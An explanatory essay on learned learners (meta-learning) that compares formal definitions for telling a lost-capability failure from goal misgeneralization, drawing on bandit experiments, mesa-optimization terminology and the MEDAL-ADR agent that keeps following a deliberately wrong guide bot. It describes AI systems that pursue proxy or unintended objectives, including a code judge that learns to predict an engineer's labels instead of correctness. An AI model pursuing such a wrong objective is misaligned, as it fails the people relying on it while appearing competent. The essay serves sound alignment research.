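# Lost competence or wrong objective: how to classify the failures of learned learners

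## Learned learners and two ways they can fail on a new task

A learned learner, or meta-learner, is a machine learning system trained on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from experience within that task. An agent trained on a single maze learns the route through that maze, but Ortega, Wang and colleagues point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general way to explore new ones.

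When such an agent does badly in a new maze, its way of exploring may not work there, in which case it has lost its competence. Or it may explore well but seek something that was correlated with reward in training and no longer is. Telling these two cases apart is harder than it sounds, and it helps to know first how a learned learner works when nothing goes wrong.

### One network, many slot machines

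The standard small example is the two-armed bandit, a game with two slot-machine levers that each pay out with an unknown probability. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory state from step to step) on 20,000 episodes of this game. For each episode, the two payout probabilities were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then stayed fixed for 100 pulls. Before each pull, the network received the last lever pulled, the last reward and the trial number. Its memory was reset to blank at the start of each episode.

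The network learns in two ways. In meta-training, the outer process, a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise total reward across all the episodes. In-context adaptation is the learning within one episode, and it relies entirely on the network's memory. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues froze the weights after training and ran the network on 300 new episodes. It still learned which lever was better. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two textbook algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index strategy, which is optimal for this problem. The plotted results average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so a typical training run probably did worse. Without the reward input, performance was at chance.

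Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write a learner of this kind as two functions:

$$y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1}) \quad \text{(output)}$$

$$s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1}) \quad \text{(state update)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest experience (such as the last action and reward), $s_t$ is the memory state, $y_t$ is the output (such as a probability for each lever), and $w$ stands for the weights. Because $w$ is fixed after meta-training, the network has to store whatever it learns about the current bandit in $s_t$. The two functions, with a fixed starting state, form a learning algorithm that no programmer wrote.

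### Why meta-training builds in a prior

Meta-training judges a strategy $\pi$ by its average loss. If task $\theta$ turns up with probability $P(\theta)$ and produces the trajectory $\tau$ with probability $P(\tau|\theta)$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbf{E}[\ell] = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_\tau P(\tau|\theta)\, \ell(\pi;\tau).$$

The loss depends on the trajectory and the strategy, and the strategy never receives $\theta$ as an input. Many tasks could have produced the same history, so the network must give the same response to that history whichever task it is in. The response with the lowest average loss weights each task by its probability given the history, as Bayes' rule prescribes.

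For prediction under log loss, Ortega and colleagues get there in a few lines. The average loss becomes a cross-entropy between $\pi$ and the mixture $P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau|\theta)$, and a cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal. Write $h$ for the history so far and $z$ for the next observation. Conditioning the mixture on $h$ gives the optimal prediction:

$$\pi^*(z \mid h) = \sum_\theta P(z \mid h, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid h).$$

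Each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by its posterior probability. The training episodes already occur in the right proportions, so the network can learn this weighted sum just by fitting them, without having to compute it explicitly.

When a learner can take actions, the goal is to maximize expected future reward, so information also has value. Wang and colleagues showed this with eleven levers. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount identified the lever that gave 5. In episodes of five pulls, the trained network pulled the eleventh lever once, then went straight to the one that gave 5.

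All this efficiency comes from $P(\theta)$, the mix of tasks in training. Meta-training turns this mix into a task prior, a built-in expectation about which tasks occur. The optimal prediction from the same data therefore depends on the training distribution. If a predictor trained on coins of every bias equally often and then sees three heads in four tosses, the optimal probability of another head is 4/6, or 0.67. If it trained on coins that mostly land tails (biases from a Beta(1,5) distribution, one of the cases in Mikulik and colleagues), the optimal probability after the same tosses is 4/10, or 0.4.

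A learned prior can hurt performance on a task with a different structure. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on bandits whose two payout probabilities always summed to 1, so a win on one lever was evidence against the other. These networks performed comparably to the Gittins strategy on bandits with that structure. But training on any of the four correlated distributions made performance worse on bandits with independent levers. Generalization among the correlated distributions was uneven. Networks trained on easy pairs (0.1 and 0.9) did well across the whole correlated range, while networks trained only on hard pairs (0.4 and 0.6) did relatively poorly on other correlated pairs.

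The same idea can also be described as task inference, which means working out from observations, actions and rewards which task one is in. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) treat the task $w$ (which no longer denotes the weights) as a hidden state, drawn at the start and then fixed. They show that an optimal learner needs only the current visible state and the posterior $p(w|\tau)$, which is proportional to the prior $p(w)$ times the likelihood of what has happened so far. The learner's job therefore has two parts, estimating the task and acting well on that estimate. They built agents that estimate the task with a separate network, trained on task information that the designers had during meta-training.

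If the prior probability $p(w)$ of a new task $w$ is zero, its posterior stays at zero however much evidence comes in, and an exact Bayesian learner would tend to settle on whichever familiar tasks fit best. A trained network only approximates Bayesian inference, so it might do better or worse. Ortega and colleagues say that the network's accuracy on combinations of input and memory state that never occurred in training depends on how well it generalizes, and they list generalization outside the training distribution as an open problem.

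### Does training actually get there?

The Bayesian argument describes the minimum of the training loss, and real training may not reach it. Mikulik and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks where they could compute the exact optimum: 10 prediction tasks (coin tosses, three-way categorical draws, exponential and Gaussian samples) and 4 two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. They trained 10 networks per task and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 episodes.

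For the prediction tasks, they measured the divergence between the trained networks' predicted probabilities and the optimal agent's. For bandits, they compared rewards, since two optimal strategies can pull different levers. On both measures, the trained networks were nearly indistinguishable from the optimal agent.

The researchers then compared internal states by fitting a translator from the network's memory states to the optimal agent's states. For coin tosses, the optimal agent's state is a running tally of heads and tails. The translated states produced outputs that closely matched the originals. Translating the other way worked less reliably, probably because the network's memory is redundant. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same tally but may leave the network in different states. The match in outputs is stronger evidence than the match in states.

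In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often matched about as well as trained ones when only states were compared, because a large random recurrent network records its input history without any training.

All the test episodes came from the distributions the networks had trained on. The only change was that episodes were extended to 30 steps, which the networks handled. The study is therefore good evidence that meta-training can install the right prior for the training tasks, but it provides no evidence about shifted tasks. If anything, we should expect a network that closely matches the optimal strategy for its training distribution to make systematic errors on a different one. Mikulik and colleagues add that the match depends on the network being able to implement the optimal strategy and on training converging to it, and that either condition can fail in harder domains.

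A network's capacity alone can change the strategy it learns. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, meta-trained recurrent networks on one distribution of bandit tasks while limiting how much information the weights could hold. Networks with the tightest limits made noisy choices based on average payouts, and those with looser limits came closer to Thompson sampling, which takes uncertainty into account.

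### Learners that adapt in other ways

In MAML, the best-known gradient-based meta-learning method, meta-training searches for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent will fit a new task. The weights therefore change at test time, unlike the recurrent network's. MAML's designers also choose its update rule in advance, whereas the recurrent network learns its rule during training. The two approaches may differ less than this suggests, since Mikulik and colleagues cite work that recasts MAML as a hierarchical Bayesian model, which would put its task prior in the starting weights.

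A language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt is also a learned learner in the broad sense, since its activations adapt while its weights stay fixed. But no one specified in advance which tasks it would learn. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise unplanned in a predictor trained on a single stream of data. A predictor with finite memory must keep returning to some memory state, and each return in effect starts a new episode with its own hidden starting conditions. They warn that designers then cannot easily control what the system meta-learns. Their argument concerns an idealized finite machine, so it is suggestive at best for language models. Even so, no one can write down a language model's task prior the way an experimenter writes the bandit network's in code.

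### What training selects for and what the learner pursues

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies the terms for the other kind of failure, a wrong objective. The base objective is the criterion the outer process uses to select among possible systems. For the bandit network, it is expected total reward. The selected system may itself be an optimizer, which in the paper's strict sense means that it searches internally through options and scores them against an explicitly represented objective. This internal objective is called the mesa-objective. It is whatever the outer process happened to find that performed well in training, and programmers do not specify it.

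"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) described meta-learning work such as the bandit experiments as the closest that existing research came to producing learned optimizers, which search for ways to meet an objective they store internally. This is a weaker claim than saying the bandit network is one. The network may keep the right tallies in memory and have weights that encode a precomputed response to each tally, with no search or stored objective. Its behavior cannot settle whether it is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure.

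For classifying failures it is often enough to use the behavioral objective, the objective that best explains what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward function from behavior, would return. The thing to compare it with is the intended objective, which the training reward correctly specified. (If the reward itself was wrong, that is a separate problem.)

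The illustration uses an ordinary maze agent, not a learned learner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so a reward for reaching anything red would have produced exactly the same scores. Redness is a proxy, a feature that accompanied reward in training but may not do so later. The agent is then tested in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. This difference between training and test conditions is called a distribution shift. The agent may go to the blue door, or it may reliably go to the red objects. It may also wander and reach neither, a case the illustration does not include.

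An agent that blunders about shows capability misgeneralization, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes as acting incompetently outside the training distribution. An agent that reliably heads for the red objects shows goal misgeneralization, because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drew this distinction for reinforcement learning and gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the distinction for planning agents as one between how competently an agent reaches its targets and whether those targets are valid.

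Both maze agents score zero. The bandit is a clearer example of different failures producing the same score. When the two payout probabilities are independent and uniform, a learner whose memory update has broken down and that pulls at random earns an average of 0.5 per pull, as does a learner that always pulls the left lever.

Looking at the choices as well as the score helps, but it can mislead. Binz and Schulz ran their networks on a gambling task with four levers. Two paid 100 on every pull but lost 25 on average after penalties. The other two paid 50 and gained 25 on average. Networks with a tighter information limit chose the losing levers more often. An observer who saw only the pulls might well infer a behavioral objective of large immediate payouts, when the researchers had actually varied capacity.

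Some failures fit neither description well. Suppose a network trained on levers that give a reward with probability 0.25 and 0.75 is tested on a pair with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and starts on the 0.6 lever. Under its task prior, winning more often than losing means it has found the better lever, so it has no reason to try the other. It scores badly even though its updating is sound by the standards of training and it is still pursuing reward. Such failures are even harder to classify when the learner must infer the objective itself from context.

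The score does not measure what the system could have done. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses this to classify failures. If the model can no longer pursue the intended goal, the failure is one of capability. Finding a behavioral objective is not enough to classify a failure either, because everything has one. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The random lever-puller also has an objective of this kind, and a usable definition of goal misgeneralization must exclude it.

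## Three formal definitions of the distinction

Informal definitions of goal misgeneralization often omit the requirement that the system remain competent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, and gives the example of an agent that goes to where a coin used to be. This explanation also covers a robot that learned to walk on carpet and falls over on ice, even though the robot's goal may be fine. The intended meaning is clear enough in context, because the explanation appears in a passage about models that acquire unwanted goals.

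Three papers give stricter definitions, which use different tests for competence and classify some cases differently. One covers only reinforcement learning, and none fits a learned learner without adjustment.

### Agents and devices

The earliest of the three definitions builds on a method for deciding whether something has a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare describing a system as a device, by writing down its input-output rule (such as "turn left at a wall"), with describing it as an agent, by naming an objective and assuming that the system acts to achieve it. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's motion better than assuming that its goal is to reach the ground, because that goal doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a neural network that plays go, the input-output rule is a huge list of weights, while the goal of winning is short to state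 and predicts a lot of the network's behavior. Either description could suit a thermostat.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of one test episode. Its probability if the system is some agent, and its probability if the system is some device, are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

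$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function the agent might be pursuing, and $d$ is a device, meaning a policy that need not optimize anything. The $\eta$ terms are priors over these candidates. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over objectives, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, and the objectives with the highest posterior values are the best candidates for the behavioral objective.

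The device likelihood is just the chance that running $d$ produces $\tau$. The agent likelihood needs a model of how well an agent pursues $R$, because if it assumed perfection, a single slip would rule an objective out. Orseau and colleagues suppose that the agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and they average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If every step has a single best action out of $A$, and the agent takes it on $k$ of $T$ steps, this works out to

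$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}} \left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-k}.$$

Twenty best moves in a row therefore have a probability of 1/21. With a uniform prior over 400 possible goals, that drops to about 1 in 8,400. If each move is instead chosen at random from four, the same sequence has a probability of $4^{-20}$, or about one in a trillion.

### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four possible moves. Each possible objective was either to reach one particular accessible square or to reach the intended goal wherever it was, and all the objectives had equal prior weight. The researchers compared four kinds of trajectory, all starting from random squares.

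| Behavior | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, policy goes straight there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Policy memorized one path and moves at random off it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

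The middle columns are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction. For the wrong-goal policy, the agent mixture scores 14.1 and the device mixture scores 30, so the behavior is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture ($e^{15.9}$). For the broken policy, the device mixture's score is lower by 3, so the behavior is about 20 times as probable under the device mixture. The reported probability of 0.0674 implies a factor of about 14, and rounding in the two scores can account for the difference.

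The broken policy's margin is narrow because it makes 50 random moves unless it happens to reach the path it memorized. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log-likelihood of 69.3, so the device mixture predicts the policy about as well as guessing would. The policy is classified as a device because the agent mixture predicts it slightly worse.

The policy that finds the moved goal also counts as an agent, and only its high reward separates it from the wrong-goal policy.

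This test mostly checks that the formula gives the intended answer on clean cases. Langosco and colleagues scripted all four kinds of trajectory to imitate the behaviors they had in mind, so the test does not show how well the formula would work on trained networks. The formula can also give a surprising answer. A policy that always walks right across the grid fits one device rule in four, since the rule only has to repeat the same move, but it fits only about one goal in 400, so the formula would favor the device by roughly 100 to 1. The agent in the coin example also heads right, but through levels full of obstacles, where no rule that simple would get it to the end.

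Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. They did not compute the mixtures for their video-game agents, and considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy objective existed. For the coin agent, they also ran experiments to decide between two candidate proxies.

### Capability as what quick tuning can bring out

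*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, defines capability and goals in terms of tasks, without using reward functions or priors. A model is capable of a task in some setting if quick tuning would make it do the task well there, where "quick" is relative to learning the task from scratch. Rewriting the prompt and fine-tuning on a little data both count as tuning. The model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning.

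Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

Their simplest example uses no neural network. An assistant learns how Alice books flights by finding weights for three features: cost, number of stops, and whether any of the flight is at night. It then books the flight with the highest weighted sum. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. In one training menu, she chooses between a non-stop night flight at cost 7, a one-stop night flight at cost 4 and a one-stop day flight at cost 8. Her weights score these −10, −12 and −13. The assistant happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2, which score them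 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights pick the non-stop flight, and they also agree on the second training menu. But between two non-stop flights, the assistant will choose an expensive night flight over a cheap day flight, the opposite of what Alice wants.

In this example, quick tuning can mean resetting the three weights. With weights of −1, −5 and −3, the assistant would book what Alice wants, so it is capable of the intended goal and the failure is goal misgeneralization. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for daytime flights. In a neural network, there is no such clear boundary between what the system is and isn't capable of, and the definition sets no threshold for how quick the tuning must be.

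In choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues look for three things:

- The model behaves well in the training setting and badly in deployment, with no further training.
- It has clear capabilities that it visibly retains in deployment.
- There is some non-trivial task on which it gets a near-optimal score in deployment.

Requiring an agent to visibly retain clear capabilities is weaker than requiring it to be capable of the intended goal. An agent could navigate well in a new environment but have no way of doing what its designers wanted there.

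### Optimal for the wrong utility

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines robust capability for a proof about whether training can guarantee that an AI system honestly reports its beliefs. The paper models an agent as a function that takes a distribution $\sigma$, a version of the environment with particular probabilities for its variables, and returns a policy. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions, with respect to a utility function, if its policy for each distribution in the set gets the highest possible expected utility.

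Let $U$ be the utility used in training. The agent misgeneralizes its goal on new distributions if two conditions hold:

- On the training distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to $U$.
- On the new distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility $\tilde{U}$, and its policies are very suboptimal for $U$.

"Very suboptimal" means that the expected value of $U$ is far below the maximum, again with no threshold.

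Lemma 1 of the paper concerns two utilities, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$, that training cannot distinguish. The training environment is ambiguous between them if they have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. $\tilde{U}$ substantially diverges from $U$ if, on at least one distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ is very suboptimal for $U$. If both conditions hold, and the training method may output any agent that is robustly capable in training, then it may output one that misgeneralizes its goal.

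The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ on every possible distribution. On the training distributions, its policies are also optimal for $U$, because the two utilities have the same optimal policies there. The training method may therefore output this agent. Since $\tilde{U}$ diverges from $U$, the agent is very suboptimal for $U$ on some distribution. This cannot be a training distribution, because the agent is optimal for $U$ on all of those.

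Alice's assistant is in this position with her two menus, since both sets of weights book the same flights. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label are both optimal in training. The two predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

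The lemma is a good argument against the view that correct feedback is enough. However, it gives no probability, and it relies heavily on the assumption that training might produce any capable agent. Shah and colleagues point out that real training methods have biases that usually make one of the candidate goals much more likely than the other.

The failure can also occur when training data partly distinguishes the proxy from the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents to find cheese that lay somewhere within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though location no longer matched the reward perfectly. If such an agent lost any reward in training as a result, it falls outside the definition of Friedl and colleagues, which requires exactly optimal behavior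 in training. Few trained networks would meet that standard. Elsewhere, Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected utility lost compared with the optimal policy. Replacing "optimal" with "regret below some bound" would let the definition cover real systems.

### Where the verdicts part

Suppose Alice wants as few daytime flights as possible. In training, the trip with the fewest daytime flights was always the cheapest, and the assistant learned to book the cheapest trip. Then the timetable changes, and the cheapest trip is no longer the one with the fewest daytime flights. The assistant still finds the cheapest trip every time, so Alice ends up with many daytime flights.

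This assistant pursues a wrong goal well, but it could not have pursued the right one, because it has no feature for daytime flights. Under the definition of Friedl and colleagues, this is goal misgeneralization, because the assistant was optimal for Alice's utility in training and afterwards is optimal for low cost but very suboptimal for Alice. It is also goal misgeneralization under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, as long as "book the cheapest trip" has a reasonable prior weight. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, it is a capability failure. Only they explicitly require competence at the intended goal, and they argue that this requirement picks out the cases of concern more precisely.

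Their verdict of "capability failure" has some merit, because no amount of better data would lead this assistant to the right weights. But the term suggests blundering, which the assistant never does. It is more informative to say that the assistant is competent at booking cheap trips but incapable of the intended task.

Researchers who need a working criterion tend to check only the first of these. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) treats low reward as goal misgeneralization. To support this, it checks how well policies perform on levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree, and how well they score on the proxy where the two differ. In one of its games, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The proxy was hard to define, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. Levels that separated the two goals had at most three reachable chests, so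 carrying more than three keys suggested too much interest in keys. Checks like these can rule out a broken policy, but they do not show that the policy could have pursued the intended goal on the levels where it failed.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. One of the example devices in *Agents and Devices* moves along the walls of a grid. Suppose a trained agent does this in a test maze and never reaches the goal. If the only possible objectives are squares to reach, as in the gridworld test, following the walls fits none of them well, so the agent probably counts as a device and the failure as one of capability. For Shah and colleagues, following the walls could be a task, and the agent does it almost perfectly. The failure is then goal misgeneralization if quick tuning would also get the agent to the goal and if following walls is a "non-trivial" task, a term they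 do not define.

### The objection that everything optimizes something

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy, in any environment, is optimal under some reward function. For example, the reward can be 0 for every action the policy might take and −1 for every action it never takes. No policy can get more than 0, and the original policy always gets 0. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one.

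Friedl and colleagues' definition is the most vulnerable to this objection because it does not restrict $\tilde{U}$. Every policy is optimal for a constant utility, so an agent that does well in training and then acts at random meets both conditions and counts as a case of goal misgeneralization. Requiring $\tilde{U}$ to diverge substantially from $U$ would exclude the constant utility, since the best policies for $U$ also maximize a constant. It would not exclude a utility constructed to fit a deterministic agent that is stuck in a corner. The objection does not affect Lemma 1, because the lemma assumes divergence.

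One reply is to put a prior over objectives. In the gridworld test, rewards tailored to the observed behavior get zero weight. For a more general prior, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each objective $u$ by $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length of its description in bits. A reward that lists every move is about as long as the list of moves, so calling the system an agent doesn't shorten the description of its behavior. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) writes the weight as $2^{-\lambda \ell(u)}$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior penalizes complexity.

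This works, but someone has to choose the prior, and the result can depend on that choice. Orseau and colleagues warn that with one otherwise attractive prior, everything may look like an agent, because the method for working out the best actions doesn't count towards an agent's complexity, while a device's description has to include its own. They suggest doubling the complexity penalty on objectives to compensate. They also call the result a subjective probability, which seems right.

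Another reply, in the spirit of the "non-trivial task" condition, is to require that success be difficult. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well they can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. When they enlarged the goal region in a small gridworld with a cliff, the task got easier and the optimal policy's measured goal-directedness toward the true reward fell. When they made a policy more random, the measure fell toward 0 for every utility function over states.

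That criterion handles the bandit player that pulls levers at random. The player that always pulls the left lever is harder to classify because, as with the thermostat, the two descriptions "it pulls left" and "it wants to pull left" are about equally long and predict the same thing.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such repair can be complete. In a maze with no cheese, every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is indistinguishable from looking for it. MacDermott and colleagues handle such cases with a rule that a system is never goal-directed toward something it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting it depends on how the modeler sets up the problem. They also question how finely to specify a goal, since a mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese,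 any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system.

Much of this can be true without seriously undermining the classification. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if some fairly simple wrong objective predicts the behavior much better than any device does, even if it is unclear which of several similar objectives the learner has. Odds of 8 million to 1 will support the same label under a wide range of priors, but odds of 14 to 1 may not, so in close cases the label depends largely on the choice of prior.

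### What changes for a learned learner

The video-game agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory, so their policy was a fixed map from the current screen to an action. A learned learner's response to the same input changes as its memory fills up, so its policy has to be the map from the whole history to the next action. That map is fixed once the weights and the starting memory state are fixed. If the policy were defined as the map from only the current input to an action, the bandit network could have a new policy after every pull.

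Orseau and colleagues already define agents and devices over whole histories, and Shah and colleagues allow histories as inputs. The gridworld test would need more work, because its devices respond only to the kind of cell in front of them and their last move. For a fair comparison, they would need a memory too.

Defining what counts as acting well is harder. In the eleven-lever game, the trained network used its first pull on the low-reward lever that revealed the best one. That pull is the best move available to an agent that does not know the task, but an observer who assumes the agent knows the task would count it as a mistake. The agent likelihood therefore has to depend on a task prior $P$ as well as a reward function $R$, written $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R, P)$. The framework of Orseau and colleagues allows this, because its agent can be uncertain about its environment and update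 on what it observes.

Friedl and colleagues' definition is harder to apply here. Their agent receives the distribution $\sigma$ and can return a different policy for each one. A network with frozen weights is the same map from histories to actions under every $\sigma$, and it can detect a shift only from what happens in the episode. It may adapt as fast as anyone could reasonably expect and still not be optimal for the new distribution. A fairer benchmark is the best that a learner could do with the same history and a stated task prior. The choice of prior matters here too, because the learner that stays on the 0.6 lever is competent under its training prior but not under one that fits the test tasks.

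The classification can also depend on when in the episode the learner is scored. A bandit learner might bring a bad habit from training and need 20 of its 100 pulls to drop it. At pull 10 it looks like a system with the wrong goal, but by pull 50 the habit is gone. Langosco and colleagues score whole trajectories, which would combine the two phases. Orseau and colleagues describe a version of the agent mixture where the objective can change partway through, with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Langosco and colleagues left this version out of their test, but it would suit a learner whose early behavior in the episode serves a different objective from its later behavior.

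For Shah and colleagues, what counts as "untuned" depends on when the learner is tested. They count prompt engineering as quick tuning, but for a language model that learns from its prompt, extra examples are also more experience of the task. Suppose a model does the wrong thing after two examples and the right thing after ten. An observer who counts the eight extra examples as tuning could conclude that the model was capable of the task all along but pursuing another goal, while one who counts them as experience could conclude that it was still learning. To make verdicts comparable across learned learners, an evaluator has to reset the memory, freeze the weights, and state how much experience the learner had before scoring began.

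## An agent that keeps following a bad guide, and four explanations of it

The best-documented failure of this kind in a learned learner involves MEDAL-ADR, an agent that learns a new task by watching someone else do it. DeepMind researchers introduced it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account.

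### Learning an order by watching

The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and five colored spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a repeating order that it doesn't know in advance. The order and the positions of the spheres change with every episode. The agent gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one, after which the sequence restarts from that sphere. The first sphere always earns a point. Following the order in either direction earns the same reward, so with $n$ spheres a randomly guessed order is correct with probability $2/(n-1)!$, or 1 in 12 for five.

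An expert bot that knows the order often accompanies the agent. During training, the bot disappears and reappears at random within an episode, so the agent has to remember the order to keep scoring. The agent gets no reward for following the bot.

A recurrent network controls the agent. At each step, the network receives a 14-by-14 grid of laser readings and the previous step's reward, according to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023), so every penalty reaches it.

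Although the reward did not favor following, two other parts of the training did. One was an extra loss for failing to predict where the bot was. The other was the curriculum, which became harder or easier depending on a measure of how much the agent gained from the bot:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

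Here $E$ is the bot's score, and the $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. A perfect follower with no memory gets 0.75, and one that also remembers the order gets 1. An agent that finds the order by itself gets close to 0, because the bot adds nothing. The researchers widened the range of training worlds when this measure rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when the measure fell below 0.75. The version of the agent they chose to study also had to average at least 0.80, so they selected it partly because it relied on the bot.

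The researchers wanted an agent that imitates, so its tendency to follow is no surprise. But the intended objective, in the sense used here, is the one the reward specified, which was to visit the spheres in the right order.

### The bad guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that stayed for the whole episode and always went to a wrong next sphere. They ran 100 random seeds in worlds 32 meters square with obstacles and five spheres. The agent kept following the bot and collecting penalties, and it scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent usually earns by doing nothing or moving at random.

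An expert bot visiting all five spheres in a flat world of that size scored 23.5 on average. A follower that entered spheres at the same rate but was wrong on every one after the first would score about −20.

Shah and colleagues also flipped the agent's observations vertically. The agent's input is a grid of laser readings, so the flip presumably put the ground where the sky should be. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They use this as their example of capability misgeneralization. A stuck agent loses almost no reward, so it scores higher than one that skillfully follows a bad guide.

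Bhoopchand and colleagues had already tested the agent with a bot that showed it a wrong path for half an episode and then left. The agent kept repeating the wrong path. They called this objective misgeneralization and found it unsurprising, since the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. DeepMind (2022) presented the failure as one its researchers had not designed, although they had built the anti-expert that exposed it.

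The penalties contain enough information to find the right order. With five spheres, there are 12 possible orders if direction doesn't matter. Suppose the right one is A-B-C-D-E and the guide goes from A to C. The penalty shows that A and C are not neighbors, which leaves 6 orders. A second penalty, for going from C to E, leaves 2, and a third, for going from E to B, leaves only the right one. An ideal learner that knew the rules and gave the guide's choices no weight could stop following it after three mistakes.

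### Four explanations

Why doesn't the agent stop? There are at least four possible explanations:

- It ignores the penalties. The reward reaches the network, but the network makes no use of it as evidence about the guide.
- It trusts the guide too much. It uses the penalties as evidence, but a learned expectation that partners are right outweighs them.
- Following is its objective. It pursues the partner's path for its own sake, whatever the path earns.
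- It cannot explore. It works out that the guide is wrong but has no way to find the right order.

The first explanation fits the training history quite well. If the guide is always right, the agent can learn all it needs to know about the order by watching, so it gains little from learning what penalties imply. The design does allow an agent to learn this, however. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained a simpler version, MEDAL, on four spheres in small empty worlds without the adaptive curriculum. It first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to test spheres and work out the order without the bot. It then completed the cycle more efficiently than the bot. When they used the curriculum to vary only the size of the world, the agent never reached that final stage.

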